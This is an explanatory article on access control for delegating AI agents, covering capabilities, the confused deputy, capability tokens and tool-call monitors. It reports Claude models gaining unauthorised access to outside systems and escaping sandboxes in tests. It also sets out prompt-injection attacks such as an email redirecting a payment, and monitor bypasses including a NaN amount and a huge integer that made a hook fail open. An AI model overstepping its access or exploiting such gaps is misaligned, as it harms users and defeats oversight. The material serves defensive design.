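# Access control for AI agents that delegate to platforms, other agents and people

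## Why agents need a different kind of permission

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with a resource such as a file, a mailbox or a bank account. Its usual rules are designed for a person who decides what to do and a program that carries out fixed code. They fit an AI agent poorly because it is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses the next action, such as opening a page, sending a message or paying someone. The agent acts on someone else's authority and often passes part of that authority on to a website, another agent or a person.

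Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange a conference trip to Lisbon for at most €900, and gives it 24 hours. The assistant reads her calendar, books a flight, hands the hotel search to a second agent (a sub-agent) and pays a person in Lisbon €40 to collect a poster. Ana could allow all this by giving the assistant her passwords. But the assistant could then also delete her calendar, book a flight for a stranger or spend her savings, and the airline's records would show only Ana.

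Impersonation means acting with another party's credentials, so that records show only that party. The alternative is delegation, in which Ana gives the assistant authority to act for her and both stay identifiable. Ana and the assistant are then both principals, a term for any person, organisation or program that can hold authority and answer for its use. Delegation requires a way to express exactly what Ana has allowed. Operating system designers have worked on a smaller version of that problem for more than half a century.

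### Lists, roles and capabilities

A smaller version of the access control problem is deciding whether a program may write to a file. For example, the program could be Ana's assistant and the file could be called "expenses".

An access control list attaches permissions to a file. The list for "expenses" names the principals who may use the file and what each may do with it. When the assistant tries to write to the file, the operating system looks up the account under which the assistant runs. That account is Ana's, because she started the program, and Ana may write to her own file, so the system allows the write. It would also allow a write from a game she downloaded yesterday, and it would let either program write to nearly every other file she owns.

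With roles, an administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as "sales staff", and then assigns people to that job. The system checks whether Ana has a role that allows writing to "expenses", and the assistant can again use all of her permissions. Roles save work when staff come and go, but they describe what a person does over months, while the assistant needs permission for a single task.

A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that names a resource and permits specific actions on it. With capabilities, the system ignores whose account the program runs under and checks only whether the assistant has presented a capability for "expenses" that includes writing. The request succeeds if Ana gave the assistant that capability and fails otherwise, whatever Ana herself is allowed to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares an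 access control list to a store clerk checking a list of credit customers, and a capability to a key that opens a locked door.

It is common to present lists and capabilities as two views of one table:

| | expenses | calendar | payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write | read, write | none |
| Ana's assistant | write | read | none |
| Payroll clerk | read | none | read, write |

Each column of the table is a file's access control list, and each row is the set of capabilities that a principal holds. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the equivalence of lists and capabilities a myth, because a static table leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to things. In the list-based systems of the time, rows stood for broad categories such as user accounts, never for individual running programs. In such a system, the assistant would have no row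 of its own, and its requests would fall under Ana's. Lists are also hard to keep current when the programs on them start and stop within minutes. But a program that holds capabilities can start another program and give it only a few of them, which is what an agent needs to do when it sets up a sub-agent for a ten-minute hotel search.

The same paper describes what goes wrong when permission attaches to an account. Ambient authority is permission that applies to everything a program does, whatever the request or purpose. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the person approaching is worthy. Opening a file in the Unix operating system works this way. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Once the file is open, Unix gives the program a file descriptor, which is very nearly a capability,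 since it refers to that one file and the program can pass it to another program.

Capabilities have their own drawback. Checking a capability confirms that it grants access but, unlike checking a name against a list, doesn't identify who is using it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that accountability in such systems "can be difficult to pinpoint". This is a serious objection for agents that spend other people's money, so a design based on capabilities has to record separately who gave each one to whom.

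### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a customer could name a file to receive its debugging output.

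Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

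Every check worked as designed. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate that this write was on the customer's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and the term is still used for a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for their own ends.

The obvious fixes failed. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to write there. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own licence and the authority of the customer who had started it. That worked for the compiler, but some applications needed more than two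 hats, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The attack worked only because the customer supplied the file name and the compiler supplied the permission. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output file instead of a file name. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, and typing the file's name would not open it.

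This is a strong argument, but not a guarantee. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with several keys can still go wrong if it tries each one until something works. It has to use each key only for the purpose the key was given for. A compiler can do this reliably because its programmer decides which key goes with which task, but in an agent, a language model may be making that choice.

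### Checking every request

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, two of which come up often in work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Tymshare's compiler broke this rule because it needed one file and received access to a whole directory. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. If Ana withdraws the assistant's permission at noon, the system can't rely on the result of a check it made that morning. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless it has been explicitly granted. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which someone soon reports, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can let things through unnoticed for years.

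The reference monitor is the component that does the checking. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the idea and sets three conditions for any implementation: nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. For an agent, the reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action and allows or denies it. The model cannot do this job itself because its behaviour changes with the text it receives, and nobody can yet verify a large model in the way Anderson had in mind.

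Inside one computer, the operating system can keep capabilities in protected memory. Ana's airline runs on other computers, so the proof of permission has to be sent to them, and cryptography makes it hard to forge. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and finding a second document with the same one is infeasible in practice. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, usually over the hash of a document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the document and that it has not changed since. An access token is a piece of data that a server issues, typically after a login, and that a program attaches to its later requests. It often carries an expiry time and one or more scopes, which are labels for classes of permitted action such as "read calendar". An ordinary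 token works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use it too. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar arrangement in which a guard checks a list once and then hands out temporary tickets. How good a capability such a ticket is depends on how precisely it names the resource and the action, and on whether its holder can narrow it before passing it on.

### When the deputy reads email

Suppose Ana's assistant now has permission to make payments and can read her mail. It is about to send €40 to the person in Lisbon when an email arrives, apparently from that person, telling it to use a new account number. The assistant pays the €40 into an attacker's account. This closely matches Hardy's story, with the email's sender corresponding to the customer, the account number to the file name, and the payment permission to the home files licence.

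This attack is an instance of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content an agent reads. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why it is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives Ana's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Filters for suspicious phrases help little, because an attacker can keep rewording the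 message.

Models vary widely in how often they act on injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, not actual thefts. The wording of the injected text also mattered a great deal. In a related comparison, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, resisted every crude injection but attempted the forbidden action in 57% of trials when the text sounded like part of the task. A model's resistance to one style of attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

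Since the model may always fail, protection has to come from limits on what the assistant can do. A permission to "make payments up to €900" would not have saved Ana's €40, because it lets the model choose the destination, just as Tymshare let the customer choose the file name. A permission to pay €40 to one particular account would have saved the money, because the altered account number would not have matched, however convincing the email. Mellafe Zuvic adds that the approved account must not come from the model's own output, directly or indirectly, because the email that corrupts the payment could then corrupt the approval as well. Many agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, control only which tools a model can use and by default don't check the details of each call.

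David C relays a blunter rule, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger cannot pay bills from Ana's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not do so either. The rule is safe, but it makes an assistant less useful, because much of its value comes from acting on the mail it reads.

### The untrusted-model test

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test, which assumes that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A system passes if the agent still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the workload (the running program) that received it, and leaves a record of who delegated what. The test also assumes that the surrounding infrastructure can be trusted, including the cryptography and the component that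 checks each action.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent shared its credential, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100. When a separate program issued the sub-agent a credential for its own task and checked each call, the hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this type, and the result follows almost directly from the set-up, because a sub-agent can perform only the one or two actions it has permission for. The simulation is still a fair illustration of how much unnecessary access the usual practice of sharing credentials gives sub-agents.

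Passing the test does not rule out harm, and a broader grant gives less protection. If Ana lets her assistant pay anyone up to €900, an attacker can take €900 without exceeding the grant.

The test also covers models that overstep without an attacker, because it applies whatever the reason for a bad action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic says its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run a model (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That finding comes from controlled tests, and a lower tendency to escape does not limit what the model can reach.

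### Ana's trip to Lisbon

Least privilege gives a different answer for each part of Ana's errand.

| Step | Authority the step needs | What Ana's passwords would add |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | See when she is free around the conference | Reading, changing and deleting every entry |
| Book a flight | Buy one return ticket to Lisbon in her name, within the budget | Buying tickets for anyone and cancelling her other trips |
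| Search for hotels | Look up rooms and prices for certain nights, without paying | Booking and paying for any room |
| Have the poster collected | Pay €40 once to one person, who may collect one poster | Paying any sum to anybody |

All of these permissions should lapse after 24 hours, and all come from Ana's original request. That request is the root grant, the first grant in a chain, made by or for the person whose authority the later grants use. The path from Ana to the assistant to the sub-agent is a delegation chain. At each link, the giver should be able to narrow the authority but never widen it, a property called attenuation. In this case, the assistant gave the sub-agent its permission to search for hotels but withheld its permission to pay.

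The parties at the end of the chain have no prior relationship with Ana's assistant. The airline needs evidence that Ana wanted this ticket. One proposal is a mandate, a signed statement of what she authorised. The person collecting the poster needs to show proof at the desk that they may collect it. The €900 limit applies to the whole trip, but the airline can see only the fare and the hotel only the price of the room. A component other than the model has to keep the running total, because an email falsely claiming that Ana had raised the budget could cause the model to apply the wrong limit.

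## Capability tokens and how they are narrowed

Ana has an account with a travel site that sells flights and hotel rooms, and an app on her phone holds a token for that account. She wants her assistant to use the account only for flights, spend at most €350, and stop after 24 hours. The app could ask the site for a weaker token. It could also make the weaker token itself, if the site would accept it and the assistant could not turn it back into the original. Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN are token formats that let the app make the weaker token itself.

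### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token format built from HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but producing the code for a new message without the key is infeasible. The code does not reveal the key.

The travel site starts with a secret key K, which it never shares, and a random identifier. It computes a first signature from the two and gives the app the identifier and that signature. The app then adds three restrictions, known as caveats, each time using the previous signature as the key:

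```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "product = flight")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "price ≤ 350 EUR")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 10 June, 09:00")
```

The assistant receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s3, but not s0, s1 or s2. When it tries to buy a ticket, the site uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. It then checks each restriction against the purchase.

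Suppose an attacker hijacks the assistant and wants an €800 ticket. Changing 350 to 800 fails because the site would then compute a different s2 and therefore a different s3. The attacker would need s1 to produce a matching signature, and s1 can't practically be computed from s3. Deleting the price restriction also requires s1, and deleting the time limit requires s2. The attacker can add a fourth restriction, which requires only s3, but the site enforces every restriction, so the €350 limit would still apply after adding "price ≤ 800". An honest assistant can lower the limit to €300 by adding a restriction in the same way before it passes the token to another agent.

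The protection works only against parties that never held an earlier version of the token. The app still has s0, and anyone who steals s0 can use the whole account.

Some restrictions depend on a party other than the site. For example, Ana might want her bank to confirm each purchase. The app can then add a third-party caveat containing two encrypted copies of a fresh key, one for the bank to open and one for the site. If the bank approves a purchase, it uses the key to create a second macaroon, called a discharge. The assistant's software must tie the discharge to the original macaroon before presenting both to the site, because a fraudulent site that received the discharge could otherwise reuse it elsewhere. The site recovers the key from its own copy and uses it to check the discharge. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security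 for such schemes and analyses several constructions. According to Birgisson and colleagues, its proofs also showed that the encryption in third-party caveats must detect tampering as well as hide the key.

Macaroons are fast. Birgisson and colleagues found that an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds on their server. Signing with RSA, an older public-key method, took 458 microseconds, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. In their test application, checking a macaroon with four restrictions added about half a millisecond to a request.

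A macaroon can permit things nobody thought to exclude, because it starts with broad authority and each restriction takes some away. If a storage service that only allowed reading adds a delete operation, old macaroons that never mentioned operations may cover deletion too. To prevent this, the service has to refuse the new operation by default or tie each macaroon to a version of the service. Macaroons can also be verified only by the site that issued them, because verification requires K, and anyone with K could create any macaroon. An airline that received Ana's token from the travel site therefore could not check it.

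### Biscuit

Biscuit, a format that began at the French hosting company Clever Cloud, replaces the shared secret with public keys. Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation of its main software library, describes a token made of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its private key. Each signature covers the block's content and a public key for the next block, and the token's holder has the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a new block containing a new public key, signs it with that private key, and passes on the new private key in place of the old one. The receiver cannot remove the last block, because the token no longer contains the private key needed to finish the shorter version. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain, so the airline could check Ana's token without asking the travel site.

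The restrictions are also more structured. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) objects that a macaroon's caveat "is basically a byte array", which leaves each service to invent its own way of writing and testing conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language of facts and rules. Ana's three restrictions look like this:

```
check if product("flight");
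check if price($p), $p <= 350;
check if time($t), $t < 2027-06-10T09:00:00Z;
```

The site supplies facts about the purchase, such as its price, and every check must succeed. Rules can also combine facts, for example to let someone read a file if they belong to an organisation that may read it. This creates a risk that macaroons don't have, because a holder could add a block containing the "fact" that it may also book hotels. Biscuit prevents this by evaluating the site's policies only against the first block and the facts the site supplies, so later blocks can restrict the token but not add rights.

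In an example on Docs.rs, a Biscuit token with four file permissions takes 249 bytes, and adding one check brings it to 385. Most of the extra 136 bytes are a signature and a public key, so a long delegation chain makes the token noticeably larger. A holder can also seal a Biscuit to prevent anyone from adding more blocks, according to Hackage's *biscuit-haskell-0.2.0.0*.

### UCAN

UCAN, short for User-Controlled Authorization Network, uses a separate signed document for each grant. In the UCAN delegation specification, whose version 1.0 is still a release candidate, a grant names the party that gives the authority, the party that receives it and the party whose authority it is. The names are decentralised identifiers, which let a verifier find each party's public key. Ana's grant to her assistant, in simplified form, is:

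```
issuer: Ana    audience: assistant    subject: Ana
command: /flight/buy
policy: [["<=", ".price", 350]]
expires: 10 June, 09:00
```

If the assistant delegates the purchase to a second agent, it signs another grant with itself as issuer and that agent as audience. The audience of each grant must match the issuer of the next, from the subject to the agent that makes the request. That agent signs the request and attaches the grants as proof. Anyone who can look up the public keys can verify the request and its grants.

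The policy language can compare values, match text patterns and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It applies only to the arguments of the request, so a policy can depend on the day of the week only if the day is one of those arguments. The travel site must also make sure the price in the request is the one it will charge.

Two features need care when the receiver is an AI agent. First, a command includes everything below it in the path, so "/flight" includes "/flight/buy" and any command the site later adds under "/flight", and "/" includes every command. Second, a grant with an empty subject, called a Powerline, automatically passes on any authority the giver later receives. This suits a person who wants the same access on a phone and a laptop, but an assistant with an unrestricted Powerline from Ana would gain every power that anyone later delegated to her.

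Each delegation adds more data in UCAN than in the other formats because it adds a complete grant, with its own names, policy and signature. An earlier version of the specification by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues describes compressing chains by referring to grants by their hashes, but the verifier still has to obtain the grants themselves.

| Format | Who can verify it | What restrictions can express | What each narrowing adds |
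|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Only the issuing service | Any condition the service has taught its software to read | The text of the restriction |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Logic rules about the request | A block with its own signature and key |
| UCAN | Anyone who can find the parties' public keys | A command, and conditions on its arguments | A complete signed grant |

### The rule behind all three

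It is possible to state attenuation without reference to any format. Let a grant consist of a set of actions A, a set of resources R, a set of recipients T to whom money or data may go, an expiry time e, and a remaining delegation depth d, which is a whole number of zero or more. A child grant c is valid under its parent p only if:

- A(c) ⊆ A(p), R(c) ⊆ R(p) and T(c) ⊆ T(p)
- e(c) ≤ e(p)
- d(c) < d(p)

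A price limit works like the expiry time, as the child's limit may be no higher than the parent's. It follows that no chain of valid grants g0, g1, …, gn can exceed the root grant g0:

1. Since ⊆ and ≤ are transitive, A(gn) ⊆ A(g0), R(gn) ⊆ R(g0), T(gn) ⊆ T(g0) and e(gn) ≤ e(g0).
2. Since d falls by at least one at each link and never goes below zero, n ≤ d(g0), so the chain is also no longer than the root allows.

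The proof assumes that somebody checks every link, and the sets of actions and resources have to match what Ana meant to allow. If she wants the assistant to read her calendar and write to her expenses file, she needs two grants, because a single grant with the actions {read, write} and the resources {calendar, expenses} would also let it write to the calendar.

The result also applies to each chain separately. If the assistant may spend €900 and gives two sub-agents €900 each, both grants are valid, but together the sub-agents can spend €1,800. Preventing that requires a shared running total, which comparing parent and child cannot provide.

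There are two ways to enforce the rule. With a macaroon, the site allows only requests that satisfy every restriction in the chain, so a looser restriction further down has no effect. UCAN treats time the same way, so a chain is valid only from its latest start time to its earliest expiry. The other way is to compare each child token with its parent and reject the chain if the child is broader. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, takes this approach. Comparison catches a mistaken or malicious grant before anyone uses it. It is easy for lists and numbers but difficult for general logic rules, because the verifier has to decide whether one rule implies another.

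### Narrowing by the holder or by the issuer

A holder can narrow a token without involving a server. Alternatively, a central issuer can create a new token for each receiver. To delegate through the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi tested, an agent presents its own token and receives a narrower, short-lived one for the sub-agent.

The computation for this exchange took 5.4 microseconds on a laptop. In practice, most of the delay comes from contacting the issuer over a network, and nobody can delegate while the issuer is offline. Birgisson and colleagues show how such delays lead to excessive permissions, using the example of a photo editor on one website that needs images stored on another. Under OAuth, the usual protocol for giving one site access to another, requesting a separate token for each image would add a series of redirects each time. Developers therefore tend to issue one token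 that covers all the user's photos and might last an hour or more. With macaroons, the editor obtained an address and a token for a single image in 5 milliseconds, and the token was valid for only a few seconds.

Narrowing by the holder is also more private. The storage site in that example can check a macaroon without learning which user is behind the request, whereas a central issuer learns about every sub-agent and its purpose. That visibility may help Ana, however, because a central issuer has a record of each delegation before the sub-agent acts, while the travel site learns of an offline delegation only when somebody uses it. Even then, a macaroon doesn't identify who added each restriction, whereas a UCAN chain names both parties at every link.

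Revoking a token is easier when a central issuer also checks each action, because it can cancel the token and everything derived from it in one place. When other services verify tokens on their own, they must be notified of the revocation. The UCAN revocation specification treats revocation as a last line of defence and favours short expiry times. A macaroon can instead require a fresh discharge from a revocation service, but then the agent again depends on a server. IETF's draft describes offline verification and an online delegation server as two parts of one design. A deployment could reasonably use offline tokens for brief, low-value tasks and an issuer for payments.

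An agent that holds a token may narrow it before passing it on, but doesn't have to. A hijacked assistant can give a sub-agent its entire token, and the proof above still holds, because the sub-agent has no more access than the assistant had. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore do the narrowing, either beside the agent or at a central issuer. Developers usually have to write that code themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found no narrowing between agents by default in three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) or in the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

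### Stolen tokens

Macaroons are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and so are Biscuits (Hackage, *Auth Biscuit*). If a token is in the text that a model reads, the agent can leak it in an email, a log or a web request. A thief who copies Ana's narrowed macaroon can buy a flight for up to €350 until the token expires. Bearer tokens also make a limit on delegation depth unenforceable, because a holder can pass on a copy without adding a link to the chain.

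The remedy is a sender-constrained token, which works only for the party holding a matching private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Dantuluri and Sundi name two standards. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the access token contains a hash of the agent's public key. For each request, the agent signs a short message containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a hash of the token. The server checks that the message is recent and was signed with the matching private key. With mutual TLS, the agent proves that it holds its private key when it sets up the encrypted connection, and the server compares the agent's certificate with a hash in the token.

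Protection then depends on the key and on how the server establishes who is calling. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built resisted all 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In a separate test, they gave the attacker the victim's workload identity (the credential that identifies a running program), and the stolen token worked. Binding also doesn't stop a hijacked agent that still has its own key. If an email persuades the assistant to buy the wrong flight, the request still comes from the right program with a valid signature.

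A bound token is harder to pass on, because the receiver has a different key. UCAN handles this well, since the giver names the receiver's key in each grant and the receiver signs the final request. A holder can also bind a macaroon by adding a restriction that every request be signed with a particular key. But if the macaroon already requires the assistant's signature, adding the sub-agent's key means that both must sign. Madden's slides on using macaroons as OAuth tokens (2024) show that the standard OAuth fields for scope, expiry and key binding can all serve as caveats. They also list reasons not to use macaroons, including the lack of a standard.

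### References inside a running system

A token has to carry proof that it is valid because it travels between computers. Within one computer, a runtime (the software that runs the agents) can keep all the permissions in its own records, so the agent has nothing to forge or copy. Unix file descriptors work this way.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, built such a runtime for language-model agents that write their own tools and start other agents. Each capability lists a resource and the actions permitted on it, along with who issued the capability, who holds it and how it was delegated. It can also include an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. An agent that starts another agent can pass on the same authority or less. Writing a new tool or loading new instructions changes what an agent can ask for, but gives it no further access to existing files or services.

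Keeping the records in one place solves some problems that are difficult with tokens. Ana wants to pay €40 for the poster only once. A copy of a token looks the same as the original, so the payment service would have to keep a list of used tokens. Zhang's runtime counts the uses itself. When it starts a new agent from a saved copy of an old one, it removes any limited-use permissions, so that copying the agent doesn't duplicate them. It also removes permissions withdrawn since the copy was made.

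Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, which included attempts to gain authority by starting child agents, restoring saved copies and adding tools. All 119 actions that took place were authorised, and the runtime blocked no legitimate action. A simple wrapper around the tools, without the runtime, allowed 20 unauthorised actions out of 29. When the runtime was used with the narrowing of child agents switched off, 1 of 120 actions was unauthorised, which shows that narrowing prevented an action the other checks missed. This result gives little indication of how often the problem would arise in practice, because the tasks were scripted and few of them depended on narrowing.

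These guarantees hold only inside the runtime. An airline doesn't recognize the runtime's records, and the records don't constrain a separate program that the agent is allowed to launch and that runs with the user's full account permissions. An agent that deals with outside services therefore needs both kinds of capability. In Zhang's design, the host software holds the credentials for remote services, and the model chooses only from a list of registered names. Ana's assistant could likewise refer to "flight purchase" while the runtime attached the token and signed the request, so even a hijacked model would have no token or key to give away.

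## Checking every tool call outside the model

A hijacked model that has no token can still cause the software around it to use one. Ana's assistant acts through tools, which are functions such as `send_money`. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments (here a recipient and an amount), and ordinary code runs it.

Even if the assistant has access to `send_money`, it may not be allowed to send a particular amount to a particular recipient. A list of permitted tools leaves the recipient and the amount to the model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has authority to take. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives an example from cloud computing, where one tool sets how many copies of a program are running. The tool is useful for adding copies,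 but setting the number to zero shuts the program down.

### What frameworks check by default

In an audit published in June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit traced each tool call from the model's output to the point where the tool runs.

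By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit control which tools an agent has but don't check the values in a call against a policy. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They may check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer choose which kinds of action to offer and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

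Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it, which changed the account in a simulated payment system. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain offers an optional component that compares tool calls with a policy and can pause for a person to decide, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes optional checks on a call's arguments. These checks protect Ana only if her assistant's developer turned them on. Stripe's own servers, which the audit didn't cover, may be stricter.

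### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a reference monitor that sits between the model and its tools. It uses rules written by the operator, and no language model takes part in the decision. When an agent proposes a payment, ScopeGate applies five checks:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument, such as the recipient's account, must be on an approved list.
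3. Money: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: the request must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeat of the same request.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error.

An early version of the money check blocked any amount greater than the ceiling. This let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that is not greater than anything. The current version fixes this by allowing only amounts within the permitted range, which excludes NaN.

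The ceiling applies to each call separately, so these checks would not enforce Ana's €900 limit for the whole trip.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of bypass attempts, which included altered tool names, look-alike characters and malformed amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts. The other 11 rounds produced nine malformed outputs and two harmless calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten ordinary calls.

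The attacks' failure is unsurprising, since an attacker's account is not on the approved list. Showing that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is harder, and ten calls are too few to do it. A check that wrongly blocked a quarter of ordinary calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Where the check runs

ScopeGate can run inside the agent's application, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the location makes no difference to security, provided that every call with side effects passes through the check and the model cannot influence the policy. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a similar assumption on Oathpost, a system that Shaw built. Oathpost can check a call in four places:

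- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of a Model Context Protocol server
- a web proxy on the agent's network connection
- a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

The gateway, proxy, hook and wrapper all consult the same policy service. In 1,865 comparisons, the first three gave the same decision as the wrapper, except in a handful of cases with an integer of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook could not convert the number, so it never consulted the policy service. If configured to fail closed, the system refused the call but kept no record of the decision; if configured to fail open, it allowed the call. Failing open was the default, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so a hijacked model could have bypassed the policy check by writing one large number.

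Where the check runs also limits which rules the system can enforce. Oathpost's wrapper has every argument but not the network address the request will go to, while the proxy has the address but not the tool's definition. On one laptop, decisions took a median of 39.5 milliseconds in the wrapper and 91.8 in the gateway.

Cloud providers now sell this kind of check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's code that checks each request against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language.

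### Progent's rules for a single task

An approved list suits a shop with one payout account. It suits Ana less well, because her assistant may need to pay someone new every week. An earlier system, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, gives each task its own rules. For the poster, they might look like this in simplified form:

```
forbid  send_money   when amount > 40
allow   send_money   when recipient = "Lisbon account"
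allow   read_email   when sender = "poster shop"
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. A rule's conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match text patterns and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". After a refusal, Progent by default returns an error message so that the agent tries another way, but a rule can instead have it stop the agent or ask the user.

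In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on. For instance, a calendar entry might show that the assistant also needs to message a colleague. An injected instruction could also prompt a change, so Progent compares the old and new rules before applying any change. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the old rules already allowed, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

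This applies the attenuation rule for tokens to a policy that changes over time. Progent's conditions are simple enough that an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, can make the comparison. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore still needs someone to approve the extra permission.

Shi and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from Progent's scope. One stays within the permissions the task needs, for example by persuading the agent to pick the attacker's hotel from several valid ones. The other changes only the text the agent shows the user.

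### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, deal with unforeseen values differently. Their system, AgentCap, uses a fixed policy but checks where each sensitive value came from. It also creates a separate capability for each approved request:

1. The model proposes a tool call and declares an intent, which it picks from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal against rules that the developer wrote beforehand.
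3. If the proposal passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.
4. A gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining uses and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match the call, and then passes the call to the tool.

The token does not list the call's arguments, so the software that carries the call to the gateway must pass on the same recipient that the policy engine checked in step 2. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that this software is trustworthy.

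Their policy for a banking agent includes these rules for `send_money`:

| Check | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Pay a bill or send a payment | The model must declare one of these purposes |
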